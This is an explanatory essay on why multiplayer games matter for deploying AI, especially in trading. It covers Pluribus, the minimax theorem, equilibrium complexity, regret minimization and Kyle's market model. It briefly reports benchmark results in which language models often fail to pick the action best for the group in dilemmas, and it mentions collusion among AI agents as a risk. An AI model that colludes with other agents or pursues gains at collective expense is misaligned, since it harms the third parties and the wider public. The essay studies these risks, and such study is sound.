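# Why multiplayer settings matter for AI deployment such as trading, and where game-playing results transfer

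## The argument and the settings it points to

In a multi-agent setting, each decision-maker's result depends on what several others do. Examples include road traffic, auctions, contract negotiations and financial markets. The best-known victories of artificial intelligence (AI) over people came in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker, two-sided games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University (Brown also worked at Facebook's AI laboratory), presented Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. They argued that the extra players mattered well beyond cards, because few real conflicts resemble chess. Journalists soon applied the argument to trading, which the two researchers had mentioned only in passing.

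### The vocabulary of games

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, treats any such situation as a game. The players are the people or systems making decisions, such as two drivers who reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does in a given outcome. For the drivers, it might be minutes saved or, if they meet in the middle, minutes lost. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face, such as "go if the bridge is empty, otherwise wait." A single action, such as going, is called a move.

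Two friends who bet five pounds on a coin toss are playing a two-player zero-sum game, since one friend's gain is exactly the other's loss. Flatmates deciding who cleans the kitchen are playing a general-sum game, in which gains and losses need not cancel. Each would rather the other did it, but both want a clean kitchen and both are worse off if neither gives in. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, and a setting can differ from it in the number of players or in how far their interests conflict. Six-player poker differs only in the number of players, because winnings and losses still add up to zero if the house takes no cut.

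A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If everyone in a country drives on the left, no single driver gains by moving to the right. Everyone driving on the right is also an equilibrium, and a visitor can't work out from the definition which one the locals follow. This ambiguity is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in the *Science* paper that introduced Pluribus that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so long as the rules favour neither side.

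Self-play trains a system by having it play against copies of itself. Pluribus learned this way, starting from random play and using no human games.

Poker also differs from chess in having hidden information, since players cannot see each other's cards. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* gives hiring as an everyday example. A firm recruiting someone does not know what other offers the candidate has, and the candidate may bluff about them. Hidden information does not depend on the number of players, which matters for trading.

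### What the researchers said in 2019

Facebook AI (2019) made the argument most bluntly in its announcement, writing that two-player zero-sum interactions are common in recreational games but "very rare in real life". It named four real tasks that typically involve several actors, hidden information or both: taking action on harmful content, cybersecurity, running an online auction and navigating traffic. Brown and Sandholm's paper lists auctions, cybersecurity and pricing as fields where people had already applied game theory's equilibrium ideas. Brown added business negotiations in an interview with Kahn (2019) for the *Fortune* article *A New A.I. Is Running the Table Against Poker Pros*.

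The authors had a commercial interest in their result being seen as widely applicable. They declared in the paper that they part-owned two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which held exclusive licences to the earlier game-solving code that makes up most of Pluribus. Facebook had no immediate plans to sell anything based on the program.

### How trading joined the list

Trading appears in neither the announcement nor the paper, although Brown knew the field. According to the biography accompanying the talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown developed trading algorithms commercially and then studied the effects of algorithmic trading at the Federal Reserve before starting a doctorate.

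Sandholm and Brown (2017) had named "financial markets" a year and a half earlier in *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. They listed markets with negotiations, security, auctions and military scenarios as areas where their work would eventually apply, perhaps in ten years, perhaps in fifty. They gave hidden information as the reason. Their program at the time, Libratus, played poker against a single opponent, so their reasoning did not depend on the number of participants in a market.

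Sandholm returned to the subject before Pluribus appeared, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, and mentioned finance and electricity markets among the fields Strategic Machine might serve. When the interviewer raised stock trading as a possible next problem, Sandholm said he wanted to push the technology into practice but did not discuss trading specifically. A little later he acknowledged that game solving had "almost no applications yet".

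*Humans Fold*, a July 2019 article in *Scientific American*, listed "financial trading" as a possible use, alongside cybersecurity, business negotiations and competitive price setting. The reason was again that people must decide without fully knowing what others are thinking or doing. Hernandez (2019) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* that Sandholm's start-ups were using similar technology in financial services and other fields.

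Trading was brought up because it involves hidden information, which two-player poker already has. The argument from the number of players may well apply to markets too, and seems to apply strongly, but nobody in these exchanges worked through that case.

### Three claims in one

The 2019 argument bundles together claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Most settings in which people deploy AI have several interacting parties.
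2. Methods built for two opponents lose their guarantees in such settings.
3. Success in a multiplayer game is evidence about success in deployment.

The researchers' claims about how common such settings are vary in strength. In their paper, Brown and Sandholm write that most real strategic interactions involve both hidden information and more than two players. Brown told Kahn that most involve hidden information, multiple opponents, or both, a much weaker claim that would be true even if every strategic interaction were two-player poker. Sandholm was more careful still, telling Popular Science that many real applications ("not all, but a lot") fall outside two-player zero-sum games. His claim is the easiest to defend, and it is enough to motivate the research.

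None of them offered a count, but *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic dilemmas, provides something close to one. The team had a language model, GPT-5.1, sort the 1,612 valid entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. The model classed 604 of them (37.5%) as involving real strategic interaction between several actors. This is a share of catalogued risks, and the share among AI systems in use could be higher or lower.

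The loss of guarantees is mathematically proven, but how much it matters to someone deploying a system is less obvious. Brown told Popular Science that if an AI system with weaknesses is used on a large scale, somebody will find them, so the system has to be unexploitable. Equilibrium play gives that assurance against one opponent in a zero-sum game. With more players it can be a losing strategy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The researchers had no proof that Pluribus was safe from exploitation, but professionals looked for a weakness over thousands of hands and found none they could use.

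Brown and Sandholm therefore set out to build a program that consistently beat strong human players, rather than one that aimed at an equilibrium. Poker suits this goal because, as Brown told Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*, researchers can measure performance objectively against people who have devoted their lives to the game. The goal is harder to apply to traffic, where beating the other drivers is not obviously desirable. According to notes on a Berkeley lecture, *Lecture 06* (2025), Brown was still arguing in October 2025 that people's intuitions about self-play fit Go and chess too closely, and that many of its attractive properties disappear outside games of that type.

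The argument is weakest in the step from a game to deployment. Brown and Sandholm concluded only that self-play combined with search produces superhuman strategies in some large multiplayer settings, despite the lack of strong theoretical guarantees. One success is enough to establish that, but not to show which other settings are like poker. Facebook AI's announcement gave a reason for caution, noting that poker players have little opportunity to communicate or collude. It added that one can construct very simple coordination games in which existing self-play methods fail to find a good strategy.

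After granting this, Facebook AI gave a second list of interactions that researchers could potentially model with limited communication and collusion: fraud prevention, cybersecurity and action on harmful content. This list does not include auctions and traffic, which were on the first. The announcement gives no reason, but the omission makes sense. Sandholm had told the Lex Fridman Podcast that two players in a three-player game may do far better by ganging up on the third, and had named auctions and negotiations among the situations where collusion can benefit players even though the rules don't provide for it. In traffic, drivers communicate constantly by signaling to one another.

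Poker also has rules that already specify the possible actions and payoffs. In the 2017 session, Sandholm and Brown said the major challenge was turning real domains into well-defined models with clear actions and payoffs. Poker doesn't require this step, so winning at it cannot show that anyone has met the challenge elsewhere.

### From opponents to shared interests

In 2020, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the objection about collusion further in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. They wrote that poker strictly prohibits collusion and that players often fold early until only two remain in the hand, so much of a six-player game may be played between two people. They studied Diplomacy instead, a seven-player board game of conquest in which nobody can win without help from others.

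Anthony and colleagues start their argument from mixed motives. They wrote that most problems of interest are not purely adversarial, and gave as examples planning a route around congestion, negotiating a contract and dealing with clients. Facebook AI had also cited traffic, but because of the number of actors on the road. Anthony and colleagues cited it because drivers have to compromise when their preferences partly coincide and partly conflict. Even a wholly selfish agent may gain by cooperating, and a program trained only to defeat opponents has had no practice at cooperation.

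This is the starting point of cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are good for them jointly. In 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out the field's open problems, focusing on situations in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a report on the risks that arise when advanced AI systems interact, sorting the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion counts as a failure because cooperation among some players can come at the expense of everyone else.

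The underlying problem, according to Cobben and colleagues, who build on both works, is that interactions between agents may end in disaster for the group even when each agent is competent and well-intentioned. Human societies have spent centuries building treaties, contracts, regulators and market structures to contain such failures, but AI systems typically enter similar situations without them. In one of the team's scenarios, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each does best if it races ahead while the other holds back, and worst if the reverse happens, but both do better if both hold back than if both race. This structure is called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across 1,535 scenarios of various structures, the 15 language models tested failed to choose the best action for the group 39% of the time. These were single choices in written stories, with nothing at stake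 for the model, so the figure is a weak guide to how often deployed systems would do the same.

The restatement changes what counts as success. Pluribus succeeded if it took chips from the other players. Cobben and colleagues measure the total payoff to everyone involved, so a trading program could make its owner rich and still be part of a collective failure.

### What could carry over

"Transfer" from games to deployment can mean that an algorithm, a trained system, a ranking or a design lesson carries over. Evidence that one of these carries over is often poor evidence that the others do.

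Pluribus learned by a form of regret minimization, a family of methods that shift towards actions that would have done better in the past. That idea isn't specific to cards, so the algorithm can be run afresh on a new problem, and Facebook AI emphasized this generality. But when a participant in the 2017 session asked about reusing the Libratus method for another purpose, they were told that many poker-specific details made the program orders of magnitude faster and would probably be irrelevant elsewhere, so what transfers may be a much slower version. Martin Schmid, who worked on DeepStack, another early poker program to beat professionals, and later co-founded a trading firm, gave a similar warning in Bloomberg's *Ex-DeepMind Trio Bring Algos, AI Poker Prowess to Tower Research* (2024). He said that financial data are so noisy that nobody can naively apply standard learning algorithms from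 games to them.

A trained system is what the algorithm produces. For Pluribus, that is mainly a stored strategy for six-player poker, which would be useless at an auction. But the same trained language model can respond to any situation described in words, so it is reasonable to ask whether its skill or conduct in a game carries over to other settings.

Anyone who picks a product by its benchmark score is relying on the ranking to hold in other settings, and results from Cobben and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it will. In Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action that was best for the group 98% of the time, compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. In Stag Hunt scenarios, where joint cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone leaves a player worse off, the order reversed, with Gemini 3 Flash at 85% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 70%. Rankings of algorithms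 may not transfer either. Sandholm said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that some methods with better theoretical convergence rates had proved slower in practice than those based on regret minimization, and that extrapolating from small games to large ones could be very misleading.

A design lesson is an idea that people take from one setting and apply by hand in another. Sandholm gave the example of the US government's radio spectrum auctions, whose designers drew on insights from auction theory without adopting its mechanisms outright. Under the rules they wrote, bidding one's true value is not the best strategy. One lesson from Pluribus is to plan on the assumption that other players may change their strategies, since opponents can easily exploit a plan that suits only one fixed response. Design lessons need the least resemblance between the game and the job, but they are also the hardest to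 test, because some of the credit for any success belongs to the person who adapted them.

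## What theory guarantees in two-player zero-sum games and what fails outside them

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a two-player poker program can be made that nobody can exploit. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies. Its useful consequences can fail, even in very small games, if a third player joins or the two players' interests overlap.

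### The minimax theorem

Suppose the loser in rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1 and nobody pays after a tie. Anyone who always picks rock will lose to an opponent who notices, so a good player has to randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Game theorists judge it by its expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all possible combinations of the players' actions, weighted by their probabilities.

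Now imagine that Player 1 has to announce a mixed strategy in advance, though not the action that chance will pick from it. Player 2 then chooses the most damaging reply. The best average Player 1 can secure under this handicap is the max-min. If Player 2 has to announce instead and Player 1 replies, the average Player 1 gets is the min-max. Announcing can't be an advantage, so the max-min is never larger than the min-max. According to the minimax theorem, the two are equal. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, state this as an equation, which in lighter notation reads

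$$\max_{x}\,\min_{y}\,u(x,y)=\min_{y}\,\max_{x}\,u(x,y)$$

where $x$ is Player 1's mixed strategy, $y$ is Player 2's, and $u(x,y)$ is what Player 1 earns on average when they meet. The number on both sides is the value of the game. A strategy that secures it is a minimax strategy, and in these games a pair of minimax strategies is the same thing as a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to pick each action with probability 1/3. An opponent who plays rock against this strategy wins, loses and ties a third of the time each, for an average payoff of 0. Paper and scissors also average 0, and so does any mixture of the three. Even an opponent who knows the strategy can't do better than break even.

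The equilibrium player doesn't win on average either, even against someone who always picks rock. Switching to paper would exploit that opponent, but a player who always picks paper is open to scissors. Brown and Sandholm point out that in more complex games, even tying against an equilibrium strategy may be difficult, and an opponent who makes mistakes loses on average without the equilibrium player having to look for them.

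### Why two opponents can prepare separately

A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, and each side might compute a different one. Suppose the first side finds the equilibrium $(x, y)$ and the second finds $(x', y')$. The first then plays $x$ and the second plays $y'$, a pairing that neither computed.

This causes no trouble, because $(x, y')$ is also an equilibrium. Since $x$ is a minimax strategy, it earns at least the value of the game against any strategy, including $y'$. Since $y'$ is also a minimax strategy, it concedes at most that value to any strategy, including $x$. The result is therefore exactly the value, and neither team could have gained by switching. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. This means a program can train against copies of itself, without ever meeting its opponent, and still learn a strategy that forms an equilibrium with the opponent's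 minimax strategy.

Interchangeability fails with only two players if they share an interest, as when a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right.

### The odd one out

Three players each pick heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three match, nobody pays. The game is zero-sum, and one player's payoffs look like this:

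| The other two pick | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both heads | 0 | −2 |
| One of each | +1 | +1 |
| Both tails | −2 | 0 |

If the other two players each toss a fair coin, they both get heads a quarter of the time, both get tails a quarter of the time, and differ half the time. The third player's expected payoff from choosing heads is then ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = 0, and it is the same for tails. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so all three tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0 for each.

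But suppose the other two players always pick heads. The coin-tosser matches them half the time and gets 0, and is the odd one out the other half and pays 2. It loses an average of 1 per round, and the other two gain ½ each, even though it is playing an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game whose rules treat everyone alike.

All three players picking heads is also an equilibrium, so the other two may have picked heads without conspiring. They may be following that equilibrium while the coin-tosser follows a different one.

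The equality in the minimax theorem fails here too. A player who must commit in advance can guarantee no better than −1, because any strategy picks either heads or tails at least half the time, and the others can both pick the opposite. A player who knows the two opponents' strategies before replying can always get at least 0, provided those strategies are independent. The max-min is therefore −1 and the min-max is 0, so the game has no single value.

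### The Lemonade Stand game

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem of fitting strategies together with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many such equilibria because rotating any even spacing slightly gives another.

Three sellers each choose a position on a clock face, where any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. One computes the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and chooses 12. Another computes 1, 5 and 9 and chooses 1. The third computes 2, 6 and 10 and chooses 6. Each has solved the game correctly, but two of them are only an hour apart. If the sellers choose independently and at random among the twelve hours, the chance that they end up evenly spaced is 1 in 72, and it falls to zero if they can choose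 any point on the circle.

The players lack a way to agree, such as a convention, a conversation or a record of where everyone stood yesterday, and more computing power wouldn't help any of them. Self-play can hide this problem because copies of one program trained together may settle on the same arrangement. The problem appears only when they meet players who settled on a different one.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

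Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, finding one is a linear programming problem, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for general-sum games, even with two players.

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that technique suits problems where the difficulty is telling whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists. They therefore use a class called PPAD, which is defined by a puzzle known as End-of-a-Line. Rubinstein (2016) states the puzzle formally in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*.

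Arrows join a vast set of points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, so they can form only chains and loops. The solver is given one point that starts a chain and has to find another end, which must exist because the chain has to stop somewhere. The solver has no map, only a small circuit that computes the next point and another that computes the previous one. If each point's name is 100 bits long, there can be $2^{100}$ points, about a 1 followed by 30 zeros, and walking the chain may take nearly that many steps.

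A problem belongs to PPAD if one can translate it efficiently into End-of-a-Line. It is PPAD-complete if one can also translate every other problem in PPAD efficiently into it. Finding a two-player Nash equilibrium, either exactly or to high accuracy, is PPAD-complete. A fast method for finding these equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including computing the prices at which supply meets demand in a standard model of an economy. According to *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023), no such method exists if certain assumptions from cryptography hold.

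These are worst-case results, but hard games may not be rare. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that, under a widely accepted assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm finds equilibria in two-player games even after small random changes to the payoffs. The survey also notes that approximate equilibria are easy to find in special kinds of games.

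Six-player poker has the same problems even though it is zero-sum, because knowing that a game with more than two players is zero-sum tells us almost nothing about how hard it is to solve. Brown and Sandholm explain why. Any two-player general-sum game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who has only one possible action and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. For example, if two drivers meet in the middle of a one-lane bridge and lose 5 each, the dummy gains 10. Nothing has changed for the drivers, so the equilibria are the same as before. Any algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player general-sum game as well.

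### Approximate answers

In practice, a near-equilibrium might be good enough. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, no player in an ε-approximate equilibrium can gain more than ε by switching strategies. For two players with $n$ actions each, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed how to find such an equilibrium in about $n^{\log n}$ steps, by trying strategies that mix only a few actions. This is quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial and faster than exponential. With a thousand actions, $n^{\log n}$ is about $10^{30}$ (using base-2 logarithms), compared with $10^9$ for $n^3$.

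Rubinstein showed that, for some fixed ε, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of every two-player game with $N$ actions in much fewer than $N^{\log N}$ steps, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. Under this hypothesis, solving End-of-a-Line puzzles with circuits of size $n$ takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Rubinstein turned each puzzle into a two-player game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, so that any approximate equilibrium of the game gives a solution to the puzzle. Since $\log N$ is about $\sqrt n$, $2^n$ steps is about $N^{\log N}$ steps.

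Golowich (2026) showed in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that the exponent in the running time grows roughly with $\log N/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ makes the exponent about four times as large. The proof used ETH for PPAD and a conjecture called PCP for PPAD, roughly that satisfying most of a problem's conditions approximately is as hard as satisfying them all. OpenAI has since proved PCP for PPAD in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

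Guarantees also weaken as the number of players grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best guarantees that polynomial-time algorithms offer for approximating a Nash equilibrium: an error of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. A known method extends an algorithm to one more player but increases the error each time, reaching about 0.8 for six players. That guarantee is nearly useless, because any behaviour has an error of at most 1.

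Deng and colleagues then showed, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for any permitted error below 1, there is some number of players at which finding such an equilibrium takes more than polynomial time. This holds even if a fixed share of the players could gain more than the permitted error by changing strategy. The number of players could be large, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the problem is hard with six.

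Rubinstein also proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that an algorithm that can learn the payoffs of an $n$-player game only by looking them up needs exponentially many look-ups in $n$ to find even an approximate equilibrium. This is less of an obstacle for real games, which usually have short rules that a program can use instead of a payoff table.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

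The original ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as essentially $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, where the exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, described in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

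The refutation does not affect the PPAD-completeness results, because they do not rely on ETH. They assume only that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm.

ETH for PPAD is a separate hypothesis, but faster algorithms for 3-SAT still bear on it, because an End-of-a-Line puzzle can be written as a logical formula and solved with them. The formal version of the hypothesis puts the running time at $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where the tilde allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms save only factors of that size, so they don't refute the hypothesis. They would have refuted a stricter version that used $2^{cn}$.

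Approximate equilibria may remain hard to compute even with larger speedups than these. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein observed that a similar lower bound follows if a related PPAD problem takes about $2^{n^\alpha}$ steps for some α above one half.

One equilibrium result did lose the assumption its proof relied on. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe a quasi-polynomial lower bound, based on ordinary ETH, for finding the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is the one a planner would want. The bound may still be true, and its proof can probably be repaired. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many ETH-based bounds hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms don't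 contradict. Its method covers translations from 3-SAT that produce very large instances, and the highest-payoff bound uses a translation of this kind.

### Regret minimization, step by step

Linear programming becomes impractical for a game as large as poker, so poker programs approach an equilibrium by repeated play. Regret minimization starts from a sum that anyone could do after losing a game. After $T$ rounds, player $i$'s regret for an action $a$ is

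$$R_i^T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(a,s_{-i}^t)-u_i(s^t)\right]$$

Here $s^t$ is the list of all players' actions in round $t$, $s_{-i}^t$ is the same list without player $i$'s action, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. The regret is how much more player $i$ would have earned by choosing $a$ in every round if the others had still played the same actions.

In a simple version called regret matching, the learner starts by choosing at random. After each round, it calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than the one it chose, and adds that difference to the action's running total. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total.

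Suppose a learner plays rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. In the second round the learner plays scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have been 1 point better and paper 2 points better.

| Action | Regret after round 1 | Regret after round 2 | Probability in round 3 |
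|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Paper | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Scissors | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |

A poker hand involves many decisions, so programs including Pluribus use an extension called counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps separate totals for each kind of situation. Brown and Sandholm describe a version that updates one player at a time. The program simulates a hand, then estimates what each alternative to that player's decisions would have led to. It can do this because in self-play it has access to every player's strategy.

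The early rounds of random play leave bad data in the totals. In plain CFR, the first round's influence after $T$ rounds is $1/T$, so it is still 1 part in 100 after 100 rounds. Weighting each round by its number reduces that influence to $2/(T(T+1))$, or about 1 part in 5,000 after 100 rounds.

### Why the average reaches an equilibrium

With a suitable update rule, such as regret matching, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose both players' regret per round has fallen to ε or less in a two-player zero-sum game. Let $w$ be Player 1's average payoff over the rounds so far, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average strategies of Players 1 and 2 over those rounds.

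Player 1's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned more than $w+\varepsilon$ against Player 2's actual play, so Player 1 can earn at most $w+\varepsilon$ against $\bar y$. Likewise, Player 2's low regret means that Player 1 earns at least $w-\varepsilon$ by playing $\bar x$, whatever Player 2 does. These bounds are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by moving away from the averages. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the pair $(\bar x,\bar y)$ approaches a Nash equilibrium. The strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back, which is why these programs store the average.

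The argument uses the same $w$ for both players, which is possible only when one side's gain is the other's loss. The bridge example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the driver who crosses first gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait they get 0, and if both go they lose 5 each. Two drivers who alternate perfectly average 1.5 each, but averaging each driver's behaviour separately loses this coordination. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time, and if both follow it independently, they meet in the middle on a quarter of their trips and average −0.5 each.

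### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee that still holds is about the joint record of play. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, one per player, such that no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept following the distribution.

The alternating drivers satisfy this. If a traffic light lets each of them go first half the time, a driver who follows it averages 1.5. A driver who always goes gets 2 half the time and −5 the other half, an average of −1.5, and one who always waits averages 0.5. Neither driver would therefore commit to always going or always waiting.

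In any finite game, with any number of players, if every player's regret per round shrinks to zero, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Brown and Sandholm note that, in the long run, a player using CFR does as well on average as the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have done. They add that CFR learns to avoid actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then actions that meet the same test once those are removed.

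These guarantees hold, but the odd-one-out game shows how weak they can be. Suppose two of the players always match each other, picking heads on half the rounds and tails on the rest, in an order the third can't predict. The third player tosses a fair coin and loses 1 per round on average. Always picking heads or always picking tails would also have lost 1 per round, so the third player has no regret. The other two average ½ each and would drop to 0 if either always picked the same side, so they have no regret either. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the convergence result allows it even though one player loses forever. Every Nash equilibrium, by contrast, gives each player an average of 0. Whether learning would ever lead to the lopsided outcome depends on the method.

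Regret is also limited as a benchmark because it compares a player's choices with alternatives while assuming that the others would have made the same moves anyway. If one driver always forced a way onto the bridge, other drivers would soon behave differently. The hindsight guarantee covers only the rounds in which the player is still learning. A player who kept learning against two players who always pick heads would soon pick heads too and stop losing. Pluribus doesn't have this protection because it plays a fixed strategy once training is over.

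### What the theory leaves open

Even when the guarantee holds, the result can be bad. Suppose two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other state does, so regret minimizers learn to race. They reach the only equilibrium, where each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both holding back. A better learning algorithm would only reach the same outcome sooner. Hao and colleagues describe the standard remedy, mechanism design, which changes the payoffs rather than the players. With a penalty of 3 for racing, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other state does.

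A method without any guarantee may still play very well, because each of the failures described here depends on something that a given game may lack. The coin-tosser loses only if the other two match, and the lemonade sellers collide because each one's best position depends entirely on where the others stand. PPAD-completeness concerns algorithms that must find an equilibrium in every game, but a program built to win at one game needn't find an equilibrium.

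Brown and Sandholm doubted that playing an equilibrium would be wise in games with more than two players, even if one could compute it. They also noted that self-play had done reasonably well in some such games, although it had failed in small games built specially to test it. None of these theorems predicts how such a method will perform against a particular group of opponents, so researchers have had to find out by playing.

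## How trading differs from a board game

In the odd-one-out game, two players can profit together at the expense of the third, even though the payoffs add up to zero. A standard model of a financial market has the same structure. The winners are traders who know what an asset is worth, and the losers are people who trade for other reasons.

### Orders, market makers and noise traders

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order accepts the best price currently available, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. A large market order can use up everything on offer at the best price. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Understanding Order Types*, an investor places a market order for 1,000 shares when the best price is $3.00, gets 500 at that price and pays more for the other 500.

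The other side of the trade may be a market maker, which the SEC's *Market Centers* describes as a firm that publishes its prices for a stock and is prepared to trade at them. The market maker risks trading with a customer who may know more than it does. A burst of buying may mean that somebody has good news, so market makers raise the price as buy orders arrive and lower it as sell orders arrive. The amount by which a trader's own order moves the price against them is called price impact.

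Many orders come from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's true value, such as selling shares to buy a house. Goldstein's lecture slides, *Financial Markets*, list hedging, a need for cash and learning how to trade as possible motives. Without noise traders, market makers could infer what informed traders know from the orders, and informed traders would earn nothing.

### Kyle's model

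*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) puts these participants into a model with a single informed trader. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) solves a version with any number $N$ of informed traders.

Everyone starts out expecting the asset to be worth $p_0$. Its true value differs from $p_0$ by $d$, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s_v$. Noise traders order $u$ shares in total, counting sales as negative, and $u$ is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $s_u$. The informed traders know $d$ but not $u$ when they place their orders.

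Market makers see only the total of all orders, $y$, and cannot tell who placed which. They set the price to their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Competition among them keeps their average profit at zero. The resulting price is

$$p=p_0+\lambda y$$

where $\lambda$, known as Kyle's lambda, is the price impact of one share.

Suppose an informed trader buys $x$ shares while the other informed traders buy $X$ between them. The trader expects to earn

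$$x\,[d-\lambda(x+X)]$$

Each extra share a trader buys reduces the margin on all of them. If the margin starts at $d$ per share and falls by $\lambda$ with every share bought, a trader whose rivals buy $X$ shares in total profits most by buying $x=(d-\lambda X)/(2\lambda)$. If all $N$ traders reason this way, each buys $d/[(N+1)\lambda]$.

The market makers' rule has to fit this behaviour. If the informed traders together buy $b$ shares for each dollar of $d$, the best estimate uses $\lambda=bs_v^2/(b^2s_v^2+s_u^2)$. Solving the two conditions together gives

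$$\lambda=\frac{s_v}{s_u}\cdot\frac{\sqrt N}{N+1},\qquad \text{joint expected profit}=s_us_v\,\frac{\sqrt N}{N+1}$$

More noise trading lowers the price impact, because any given order is less likely to carry news. It also raises the informed traders' profit.

### Why informed traders would like to hold back

Let $s_v$ be $1 and $s_u$ be 1,000 shares. A single informed trader then faces a price impact of 50 cents per 1,000 shares and earns $500 on average. Several informed traders could jointly copy that strategy by splitting the single trader's order equally.

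| Informed traders | Joint profit when competing | Each, competing | Each, sharing the single-trader strategy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 2 | $471 | $236 | $250 |
| 5 | $373 | $75 | $100 |
| 10 | $287 | $29 | $50 |

Competition costs each trader only $14 when there are two of them, but five traders lose a quarter of what they could have made. Dridi and Germain quote a comparison with an oligopoly, an industry with a few large firms, where total profits also fall as more firms join.

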